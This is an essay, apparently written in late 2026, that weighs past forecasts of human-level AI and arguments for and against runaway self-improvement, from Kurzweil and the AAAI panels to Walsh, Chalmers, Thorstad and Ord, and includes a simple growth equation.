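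Allen and Greaves thought AI was too brittle to infer, for example, that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A commenter on the 2011 thread suspected that by the time a machine could do this, "Strong AI" (roughly, human-level AI) would not be far off. Language models have made inferences of this kind for years. They now also prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but they still fail at much ordinary paid work.

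Premise 2 is therefore false as a general rule about advanced software. People can build machines that converse, write programs and do original mathematics without first having a scientific theory of cognition. A defender of Allen and Greaves could correctly reply that they were talking about software able to "spark the singularity", which does not yet exist. But premise 2 seemed plausible in 2011 because nobody had seen software with broad ability that was built without such a theory. Such software now exists, so the premise has lost its original support.

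A stronger version of the complexity argument has held up less well. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argued that no model or algorithm could be complex enough to come close to human linguistic and social skills, and that machine rule was therefore mathematically impossible. ChatGPT was released the same year. The social skills of its successors are still debatable, but it is very hard to argue that their use of language comes nowhere near a person's.

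Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) think brain science may help supply what AI still lacks. Current AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. They argue that this is because some brain functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, so a model that learns from what people write and do gets little information about them. These functions, which they call "cognitive dark matter", include lifelong learning, common-sense reasoning, emotional intelligence and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). They propose training models on other kinds of data, such as records of people's eye movements while they think.

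This is a much weaker claim than Allen and Greaves made. Mineault and colleagues want measurements that a network can learn from even before anyone has a theory that explains them. Their diagnosis is also still a hypothesis. It fits the unevenness of today's systems, but so does the simpler idea that developers have trained them more on some tasks than on others. The tightrope walker example is a reason for caution, because it also once seemed to show a gap that only a theory of the mind could fill.

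### Kurzweil's route and Kurzweil's dates

The outcome favours Kurzweil on whether AI could advance quickly, but engineers did not take the route he had emphasised. In his next book, *How to Create a Mind*, he wrote that reverse-engineering the brain might be "the most important project in the universe". According to a sceptical review, *Ray Kurzweil’s Dubious New Theory of Mind* (2012), he also offered a theory that he said described the basic algorithm of the neocortex. The leading AI systems did not come from that theory or from brain scans. They do use networks of simple connected units, an idea borrowed from the brain, but it dates from the 1940s, long before the scanning technology Kurzweil was counting on.

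Kurzweil's schedule for brain science also looks doubtful. In 2010 he expected people to understand the brain's basic principles of operation within two decades. The biologist PZ Myers replied in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010) that the number of years hardly mattered, because Kurzweil had given no reason for any date beyond his faith in exponential growth. Four of those years remain, and Mineault and colleagues report that the large neuroscience datasets they would need for training do not exist.

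Nobody has yet copied a human brain, and literally copying a person is even further off. Kurzweil calls a person "a mind file" and hopes to bring back his dead father, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) objects that nobody can yet read memories from a living brain. On the 2011 thread, a student who worked with brain-mapping data had seen software reconstruct the wiring of a piece of mouse brain with more than 95% accuracy, and expected no prohibitive engineering obstacles in the next 25 years.

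None of this settles the dates. Kurzweil could still be right about 2029 for a reason he did not expect, because the growth in computing power he forecast also made large-scale training affordable. But his target is harder than holding a conversation. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner*, he predicted that by 2029 computers would match and then quickly exceed people in the areas where people were still superior, which would have to include ordinary paid work. If some other obstacle holds AI up until 2045, Allen and Greaves will have been right about the date, even though their reason for it has already failed.

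## The 2009 AAAI panel and researchers who later changed their minds

Allen, Zorpette and the other critics discussed so far spoke only for themselves, and many did not work in AI. In 2008 the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of 25 prominent researchers to consider where AI was heading. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, co-chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and wanted the public to know that. About five years later, Selman reported that many of his colleagues had changed their minds.

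### The panel at Asilomar

AAAI asked the panel to consider the nature and timing of future AI successes, whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, and what researchers could do in advance. As background, it cited Good on the intelligence explosion, Vinge on the singularity, and popular films about machines that escape control. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that some panelists thought outsiders had come to see the matter as urgent, and mentions Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it.

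Several panel members were roboticists. Sebastian Thrun had led the team whose driverless car, Stanley, won a desert race in 2005, and Manuela Veloso and Peter Stone built teams of robots that play football. Others, such as Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, worked on machine learning. Oren Etzioni, who later polled AAAI's Fellows about superintelligence, was also a member.

The members split into three groups, on the pace and control of AI, shorter-term disruption, and ethics and law. They talked by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, and the co-chairs hoped to produce an equally crisp report. But they thought the biologists had faced a much more urgent problem, because AI was making only "relatively graceful, ongoing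 progress".

In their August 2009 interim report, Horvitz and Selman described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They did not deny that human-level AI was possible. The group on pace and control suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turning attention to nearer-term problems.

Horvitz and Selman published almost no reasons for this scepticism. They recommended sharing the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort", but did not set it out. The nearest thing to a reason was their remark that AI researchers found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to expect human-level AI late, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen once such a machine existed, which is the subject of Good's argument. They also gave no probabilities or dates, although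 AAAI had asked about timing. Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion", even though the panel was already proposing to reassure the public about it.

The panel predicted nearer dangers better. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to study individuals in depth and then act against them, though the co-chairs knew of no cases yet. By 2025, romance scammers were using AI to change their faces during live video calls, as a later AAAI panel reported (AAAI, 2025).

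That later report also helps explain the mood of 2009. AI had been through several "winters", when disappointment followed researchers' excessive promises, and those who stayed in the field learned to leave speculation about the future to philosophers such as Bostrom. That is a sensible rule for someone tempted to overpromise, but the panel was also making a forecast when it told the public that a radical outcome was unlikely, and it needed grounds for that forecast as much as Kurzweil did for his.

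A book on the singularity reprinted the report, which still had no final version, as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, and added two replies. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the panel's caution reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He warned that one might come fairly soon and that dismissing such scenarios could prove a historic mistake. Vinge, surprisingly, did not contest the panel's scepticism, and he praised its interest in software that helps people and machines work together.

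### Selman on why opinion shifted

Selman returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He recalled that in 2009 most warnings had come from people outside AI and that the panel had found them alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

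Selman thought the main cause was that machine perception had begun to work. For fifty years, researchers had written reasoning and planning programs on the assumption that another system would supply information about their surroundings, but robots could not see or hear in any useful sense. His example was Thrun's Stanley, which he described as having driven "blind". Once a program could recognise objects and speech, engineers could connect it to decades of work on planning and reasoning.

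Perception had improved because of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Its central ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman took this as support for Moravec, who had blamed AI's long stagnation on slow computers. Selman added that the advance had surprised the field and that many researchers had already abandoned neural networks. The panel's one published reason, the disappointing pace of progress, reflected the methods then in favour and turned out to be a poor guide to how neural networks would progress.

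Selman still listed common sense among the unknowns. For example, a program told that a large ball crashed through a table because it was made of Styrofoam has to know about materials to work out that "it" means the table. Language models now answer such questions routinely. Selman also reported that researchers who saw human-level AI approaching had no consensus on what to do about it.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

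Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio sharply reduced their estimates of how long AI would take to reach human level, while LeCun remained confident that language models would not reach it.

Hinton left Google that May. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did, in an interview quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. Within days he tweeted a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

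He had two main reasons. First, he compared the AI of 2018 with that of 2023 and extrapolated the same amount of change into the future. Second, he thought neural networks might learn better than brains do. He estimated that the largest language models had about a hundredth as many connections as a brain, yet held far more general knowledge than any person. Many copies of one model can also train on different material and then share what they learn by combining the changes to their connections, whereas people have to teach one another slowly, in words.

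The comparison with the brain is better evidence that machines could surpass people than it is for any particular date. It also favours machines less than it seems to, because a language model is trained on thousands of times more text than a person could read in a lifetime. A network that stores a lot of information in few connections may still need far more examples than a child to learn something new. Hinton's predicted range is 2028 to 2043, so it is too early to judge whether he was right.

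Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He said he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, but that AI could now converse well enough to pass for a person. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. Both ranges include decades, so the main change was that they no longer ruled out an early arrival.

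Neither man had an obvious wish for the conclusion he reached, so the charge that people believe in the singularity for comfort does not fit them. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton regretted his life's work because of the ways people might misuse it.

### Scott Aaronson's revision

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has documented his change of mind in unusual detail. In *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), an essay replying to Kurzweil's book, he guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia". He accepted that a singularity was compatible with the laws of physics, but was not convinced that it would come even by 2300.

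Two of his five reasons bear directly on the date. The more important was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to answer first. He avoided working on P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his own field, for the same reason. The other was his experience as a student at Cornell, where he learned from Selman and programmed the university's robot football team. Programming the team taught him how to make robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. His remaining reasons were that such a distant goal might turn out to be the wrong one, that other people were already thinking about the singularity, and that humanity might not survive long enough to see it.

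Yudkowsky, who had taken part in Hanson's 1998 discussion, answered in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance for knowledge. He argued that a problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, however close the solution is. He wrote that powered flight had looked fifty years off or impossible a century before it was achieved, and still did five years before.

In 2009 Aaronson told Yudkowsky that, for all he knew, superhuman AI might take thousands of years. Critics brought this up in December 2023, and Aaronson agreed in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong. He argued in his defence that Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, and had not foreseen that engineers would get so far by enlarging neural networks. Kurzweil had foreseen rapid progress, but he gave such precise dates that Aaronson could not believe he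 had a sound method.

Aaronson thought his real mistake was demanding evidence from people who predicted a dramatic change but not from people who predicted that there wouldn't be one. He had believed he was expressing extreme uncertainty, but in practice he was assuming that things would stay much as they were. The same criticism applies to the 2009 panel.

He asked his readers whether they had seen the boom coming. Misha Belkin, who studies machine learning theory, had not. He wrote that in 2010 theory suggested such progress should have been impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, found some of Kurzweil's forecasts wildly optimistic, but admitted that Kurzweil's past predictions had been better than his own.

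Another reader, Mark Srednicki, still saw no sign that human-level AI was close. He noted that ChatGPT couldn't yet multiply, and proposed testing whether an AI could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem (a formula for roughly how many primes there are below a given number) from only the elementary facts it needs. Less than three years later, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a far harder theorem that gives a much sharper estimate of the same quantity. That was not quite his test, because the AI could draw on all the mathematics written since.

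### Whether AI will settle P versus NP

By late 2026 researchers were making forecasts about P versus NP, Aaronson's old example of a problem too hard to be worth thinking about. Lance Fortnow, who has studied it for decades, explains it with an example from Facebook. Suppose someone wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the possible ones. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts think the answer is no, written P ≠ NP, but a proof has to rule out every fast method, including those nobody has thought of.

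AI began to produce proofs of this kind in the autumn. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. One settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

In November Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a, b* and *c, d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. For a table with *n* rows, computing the determinant takes at most about *n*³ steps, but the best known method for the permanent takes about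 2ⁿ. Anthropic proved that computing the permanent takes at least *n* raised to a power that grows roughly as the cube root of the logarithm of *n*, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*¹⁰⁰.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% and declined to guess when a proof might come. The next day, after OpenAI had proved that no method of multiplying matrices can beat a certain speed, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He had never expected such a limit on matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

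He also wrote that the week resembled the beginning of an AI singularity as he had always imagined it, and hoped that it would stay confined to hard mathematics. Five days earlier, Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported without endorsement that many of the smartest people he knew expected recursive self-improvement within 12 to 18 months. Still, he had gone from placing the singularity centuries or millennia away to wondering whether it had already started.

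Fortnow saw the same proofs but did not change his mind. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), he repeated that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show, among other things, that no neural network of manageable size, whatever numbers it contains, can solve the Facebook problem. Nobody has a good explanation of why neural networks can do what they do, let alone of what they can't do. He compared setting language models to work on the problem with getting many cavemen to cooperate on reaching the moon.

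Aaronson reasoned in much the same way in 2008, when he inferred a long wait from the lack of any promising approach. One of Fortnow's readers objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. If so, being confident that AI will fail is like being confident that people would fail even with several hundred years to work, and mathematicians have often solved problems that once looked hopeless.

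Fortnow's own record is also a reason for caution. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from checking the informal proofs in his papers and filling in the details. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He had given up predicting what AI would prove next, except for P versus NP, which he thinks needs new techniques that AI won't invent on its own.

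His co-blogger Bill Gasarch has reported evidence against that exception. It concerns the number of colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 a researcher used a specially designed graph of 1,581 points to raise the known minimum from four to five. OpenAI's AI raised it to six by proving that any five-colouring would imply a more orderly kind of five-colouring, and then that no such orderly colouring exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, says he at first assumed that the AI had searched for a bigger graph. He considers its proof a new approach to a problem where searching had reached its limits.

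In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls that in January 2026 he expected the Unique Games Conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years. OpenAI released a proof that October. This doesn't mean a proof of P ≠ NP is imminent, since the remaining gap may be much larger than the ones AI has crossed, but a lifetime is a long time to be confident about. And even if Fortnow is right, people haven't solved the problem either, so it wouldn't show that AI lacks an ability people have.

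### The 2025 panel and its survey

AAAI convened another panel in 2024 under its president, Francesca Rossi of IBM. Seven members of the 2009 panel served again: Horvitz, Selman, Stone, Etzioni, Thomas Dietterich, Alan Mackworth and Milind Tambe. Brooks also joined. This time the panel also surveyed the wider AI community and received 475 responses, 67% from academics and 19% from corporate researchers. About a fifth of the respondents were students.

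In the result that made the news, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Landymore describes AGI in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* as AI that matches or surpasses human cognition.

The 76% figure is correct, but news reports tended to apply it to the whole sample. TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough*, for example, refers to three-quarters of the 475 researchers. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose public perceptions of AI and 31% chose AI with a physical body. If a similar share chose AGI, the 76% is a proportion of roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in the subject to select it.

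People also often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far away, but the question was not about timing. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 but thinks it will take one more new idea would have answered "unlikely", and so would someone who thinks AGI is impossible. The panel was not pessimistic about whether AGI is possible. In his chapter on AI with a physical body, Mackworth found no intrinsic obstacle to human-level performance or beyond.

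Other answers indicate what respondents thought was missing. Among those who chose reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that programs manipulate explicit facts and rules, as in logic. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the panel saw in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events. In *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), the chapter that Brooks chaired, 79% of those who answered disagreed that public perceptions of AI matched reality. Most also wanted a public, regularly checked collection of predictions about AI.

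### Whether scaling is enough

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, agreed with the majority. In an interview that Fortune (2025) reported, he said that enlarging language models would not be enough to produce human-level AI. He thinks human-level AI is possible but needs a different design, in which a machine learns a "world model" that predicts the results of its actions, and plans with it.

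One of his arguments is that text contains too little information. In 2024 he estimated that a large language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, by his estimate, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much. But most of what the eyes send to the brain is repetitive, so a child can learn far less from it than the number of bytes suggests. Children born blind also grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. The argument is more persuasive about robots, which need to know how objects move, than about intelligence in general.

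LeCun also argued that a language model's errors accumulate because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, the chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model can't repair a mistake.

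The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much depends on this assumption. It fills 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If the AI had made an uncorrectable error an average of once every million lines, its chance of finishing without one would have been about 1 in 36 million. It succeeded because it could find and fix its errors.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well only to cases that resemble their training examples. In one experiment he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it copied the other digits but put 0 at the end, whereas a person would have seen the rule and put 1. Marcus concluded that AI needs symbolic methods alongside neural networks, much as most of the respondents on reasoning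 later did.

The mathematics of 2026 partly supports both sides of that dispute. Lean is a symbolic system of the kind Marcus recommends, and the results would be much less trustworthy without it. But neural networks found the proofs that Lean checked, including the new approach to colouring the plane, and it is hard to describe that as staying close to the training examples. These results don't show that AI will do as well in every job, because few jobs have a program that can instantly check each step.

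By contrast, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in early 2025 that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said AGI could come as early as 2026. Fortune pointed out that such predictions help justify enormous investments. With less than a month of 2026 left, AI still fails at much ordinary paid work, so Amodei's earliest date looks too early and the 76% have not been proved wrong.

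LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops world models, so his own work now depends on the claim. The dispute may be hard to settle. In early 2025, "scaling up current approaches" suggested larger language models and more data, but today's systems are also trained on problems with checkable answers, use tools such as Lean and work in teams. If one of their successors reaches AGI, the survey's majority could still maintain that scaling alone did not produce it.

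## Toby Walsh and the case against runaway self-improvement

LeCun and Marcus doubt that today's methods will produce human-level AI. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, was willing to assume that some method would. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, an article for AAAI's magazine, Walsh (2017) predicted superhuman AI in thirty or forty years but argued that it would not lead to runaway self-improvement. He gave six arguments against a singularity, by which he meant exponential growth in a machine's intelligence once the machine could redesign itself. Some of the best replies are in David Chalmers's analysis of Good's argument, published seven years earlier, and in an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen.

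### Speed, thresholds and learning to learn

Enthusiasts often point out that electronics is much faster than nerve cells and keeps getting faster. Walsh, adapting a remark of Vinge's, answers that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good answer only to the claim that faster hardware is enough. The case for runaway self-improvement starts with a machine that can already do AI research, and a researcher who thinks faster gets more done. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, also doesn't count a faster machine as a more intelligent one, but he adds that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

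Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they are less special than they thought, and it isn't clear whose intelligence a machine would have to exceed, an average person's or that of the cleverest person who ever lived. The reply is that the human level matters because people currently do the AI research. On Chalmers's account, the process begins when a machine is better at designing AI than its own designers were. Walsh anticipated this reply and said it assumes that people are clever enough to build such a machine. It does, and Chalmers lists the possibility that they aren't as one way the argument could fail, though he thinks this unlikely. He also notes that the process could in principle start with a machine well below human level, if it were good enough at improving itself.

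The evidence from 2026 supports Walsh's claim that human-level intelligence is not a special threshold, but it doesn't support his conclusion about runaway self-improvement. AI has begun to speed up AI research while still failing at much ordinary paid work, so this acceleration did not require human-level AI.

Walsh thought one of the strongest arguments against runaway self-improvement was that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. By 2017 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but a network that recognises speech does nothing to improve deep learning, and people had worked hard for every advance in the method. People also find it much easier to learn a particular task than to become better learners.

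Chalmers had a reply to this that avoids the word "intelligence". His argument needs only one ability. People must be able to build a machine that has more of it than they do, and that machine must be correspondingly better at building machines with the same ability. He suggests programming. If other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, improve with programming ability, they will increase rapidly too. Speech recognition doesn't meet these conditions, but programming is a good candidate because much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments.

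Walsh saw no reason why a system that learns a task should also be able to improve the learning algorithm. Machines have since begun to contribute to such improvements. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists cases in which AI found better methods for training neural networks (2016), found a more efficient way to multiply matrices (2022) and, more recently, helped to write the code for new AI systems. Of the six arguments, this one has held up least well, though these cases leave open whether such improvements come fast enough for a runaway.

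### Limits on any machine

Like Nielsen in 1998, Walsh points out that physics limits any machine, and he suspects that intelligence has limits of its own. He compares them to Dunbar's number, the observation that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships, apparently because of their brain size. He concedes that human intelligence may not be near the limit, but he sees little reason to think the limit is far above it. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit only recently.

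Ord's list of possible ceilings strengthens Walsh's argument. An intelligence explosion could stop long before it reached any physical limit, either because neural networks can do no better or because they lack training data about skills that nobody writes down. Such a ceiling might be a little above human level or very far above it.

Walsh also argues from computational complexity that some problems require so much more computation as they get larger that even exponentially improving computers soon fall behind. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Every known method that guarantees the shortest route can take exponentially longer as the list grows.

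In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen points out that such results concern exact answers in the worst case. Programs have found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Walsh had acknowledged that most of the theory concerns worst cases, and answered that approximate methods have limits too.

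AI systems do face limits, but people face the same ones, and one player can beat another without either solving the game. Branwen's example is chess. In 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, and Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had peaked at 2882. The rating formula predicts that Komodo would score about 94% of the points against Carlsen. If it won each game with that probability, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

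Complexity theory rules out an all-powerful machine but not one far more capable than people. It would rule out runaway self-improvement only if the difficulty of building a better AI grew faster than the AI's ability to build one, and whether that happens is the central issue.

### Diminishing returns in a simple model

Walsh's remaining argument, his objection to Good, is that the gains from self-improvement may shrink. AI projects usually make easy gains first and then struggle, so a system could improve itself for ever without getting far. If its first improvement adds half of its original intelligence and each later gain is half the last, it will never reach twice its original level. Chalmers considers a similar pattern, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, leaving the system only about 21% above its starting point.

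Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubted that they would prevent an intelligence explosion. He defended a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he wrote that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

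In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad finds this evidence much too thin. He objects that it is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He also says that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such a machine. Both objections are sound, and the proportionality thesis needs better evidence than Chalmers gave.

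A short equation makes the disagreement more precise. Let *I* be the capability of AI, and suppose that AI does the research, so that the speed of progress depends on *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*p*

The constant *c* is the speed of progress at the start, when *I* is 1. The exponent *p* measures how much progress speeds up as capability rises. More capable AI does more research, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, and *p* reflects the net effect. When *I* doubles, progress gets faster by a factor of 2^*p*, which is about 1.4 if *p* is 0.5, 2 if *p* is 1, and about 2.8 if *p* is 1.5.

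With *c* at 0.1 a year, the solutions are:

- for *p* = 0.5, *I* = (1 + 0.05*t*)²
- for *p* = 1, *I* = e^(0.1*t*), which is ordinary exponential growth
- for *p* = 1.5, *I* = 1/(1 − 0.05*t*)²

| Year | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Any value of *p* above 1 makes *I* infinite at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects this literally, since something would intervene first, but *I* could still rise enormously before then. The three columns are nearly the same for the first five years, so distinguishing them early would require very precise measurements.

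A *p* below 1 means diminishing returns, but milder ones than Walsh described. With *p* at 0.5, the percentage growth rate falls every year, yet capability keeps rising without limit. In Walsh's halving example, capability levels off, which never happens in this equation for any value of *p*.

Growth without a runaway could still transform the world, because its speed also depends on *c*. If *c* is 1 instead of 0.1, even a *p* of 0.5 multiplies capability by 36 in ten years and by 121 in twenty. In a simpler case from Ord, AI makes research ten times faster with no further acceleration, and a decade of progress arrives every year. Walsh's suggestion that AI's impact might be less dramatic without a runaway holds only if steady progress is also fairly slow.

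The value of *p* also depends on the units. Walsh noted, as a mathematical quibble, that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This makes it hard to say whether AI is improving exponentially. Ord shows that the choice of scale matters less for a true runaway, because if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm.

### Whether difficulty outruns the researchers

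Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argued that the difficulty of improving AI would prevent runaway self-improvement. In his example, which Branwen quotes, the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70% of the AI's own intelligence. Branwen objects that this can't be right as it stands, because the AI could copy itself and get a mind 100% as intelligent.

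Naam put the point better in a follow-up post, where he argued that doubling a mind's intelligence probably more than doubles the work of building it, and might quadruple it. If the work quadruples, each small increase in intelligence takes work proportional to *I*. If the AI also works at a rate proportional to *I*, the two cancel and *p* is 0. Capability then rises by the same amount every year, from 1 to 3 over the twenty years of the example.

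Naam is therefore right that difficulty of this kind would prevent a runaway. But the square was only an illustration, and nobody has measured how quickly the difficulty rises. Branwen also points out that Naam holds computing power fixed, whereas a capable AI could obtain more computers. And even diminishing returns can add up to a large advantage. A human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Branwen assumes that each extra neuron added less than the last, but people still came to dominate the planet.

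Thorstad gives figures to show that research gets harder over time. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it yielded less than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because the industry put in far more money and labour. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, since the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

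This is true, but it doesn't establish that *p* is below 1. Ord explains why with an equation that economists use for the growth of technology. Suppose AI systems do the research and *A* is their efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a given set of computers can provide. Doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers. If λ measures how much extra researchers help (less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work) and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, then

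*p* = 1 + λ − β

A runaway requires λ to be larger than β. *p* can therefore be above 1 even if ideas become steadily harder to find, provided the supply of researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

Thorstad's chip figures illustrate this. Research productivity fell eighteenfold, so the industry needed about eighteen times as much research to keep up the pace. But over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, which multiplied it about three million times. If the researchers had been programs whose numbers grew in step with the chips, there would have been three million times as much research, far more than was needed. In Ord's formula, β would be about a fifth of λ, and *p* would be above 1. The calculation shows that the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find is not evidence against a runaway, but it doesn't predict what AI will do, because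 real chip research also needed factories that cost billions of dollars.

Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. Ord's remarks about units are a partial answer. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The argument is harder to dismiss for Thorstad's other examples, such as weather forecasting.

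His most persuasive point is about how long the growth must last. To leave people far behind, AI would have to keep accelerating while its capability rose perhaps a thousandfold, and a few years of fast growth are weak evidence that it will. He uses world population as an example of growth that did not keep accelerating. According to Ord, the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size for most of history, which corresponds to a *p* of 2. A famous 1960 model extended this pattern and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at about 11 billion by 2100.

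### Environments and bottlenecks

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a different argument against runaway self-improvement in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system and can't grow on its own as a "brain in jar". He claimed that a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, that children who grow up outside human society never acquire human intelligence, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. In his view, civilisation as a whole improves AI, at a roughly linear pace.

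Yudkowsky replied at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that similar reasoning would lead to false conclusions, such as that no human can walk on the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. He considered the differences between people tiny compared with the possible differences between minds. He accepted that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but saw no reason why it should need decades rather than days. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had just taught itself Go in three days, without studying any human games, and played far better than any person.

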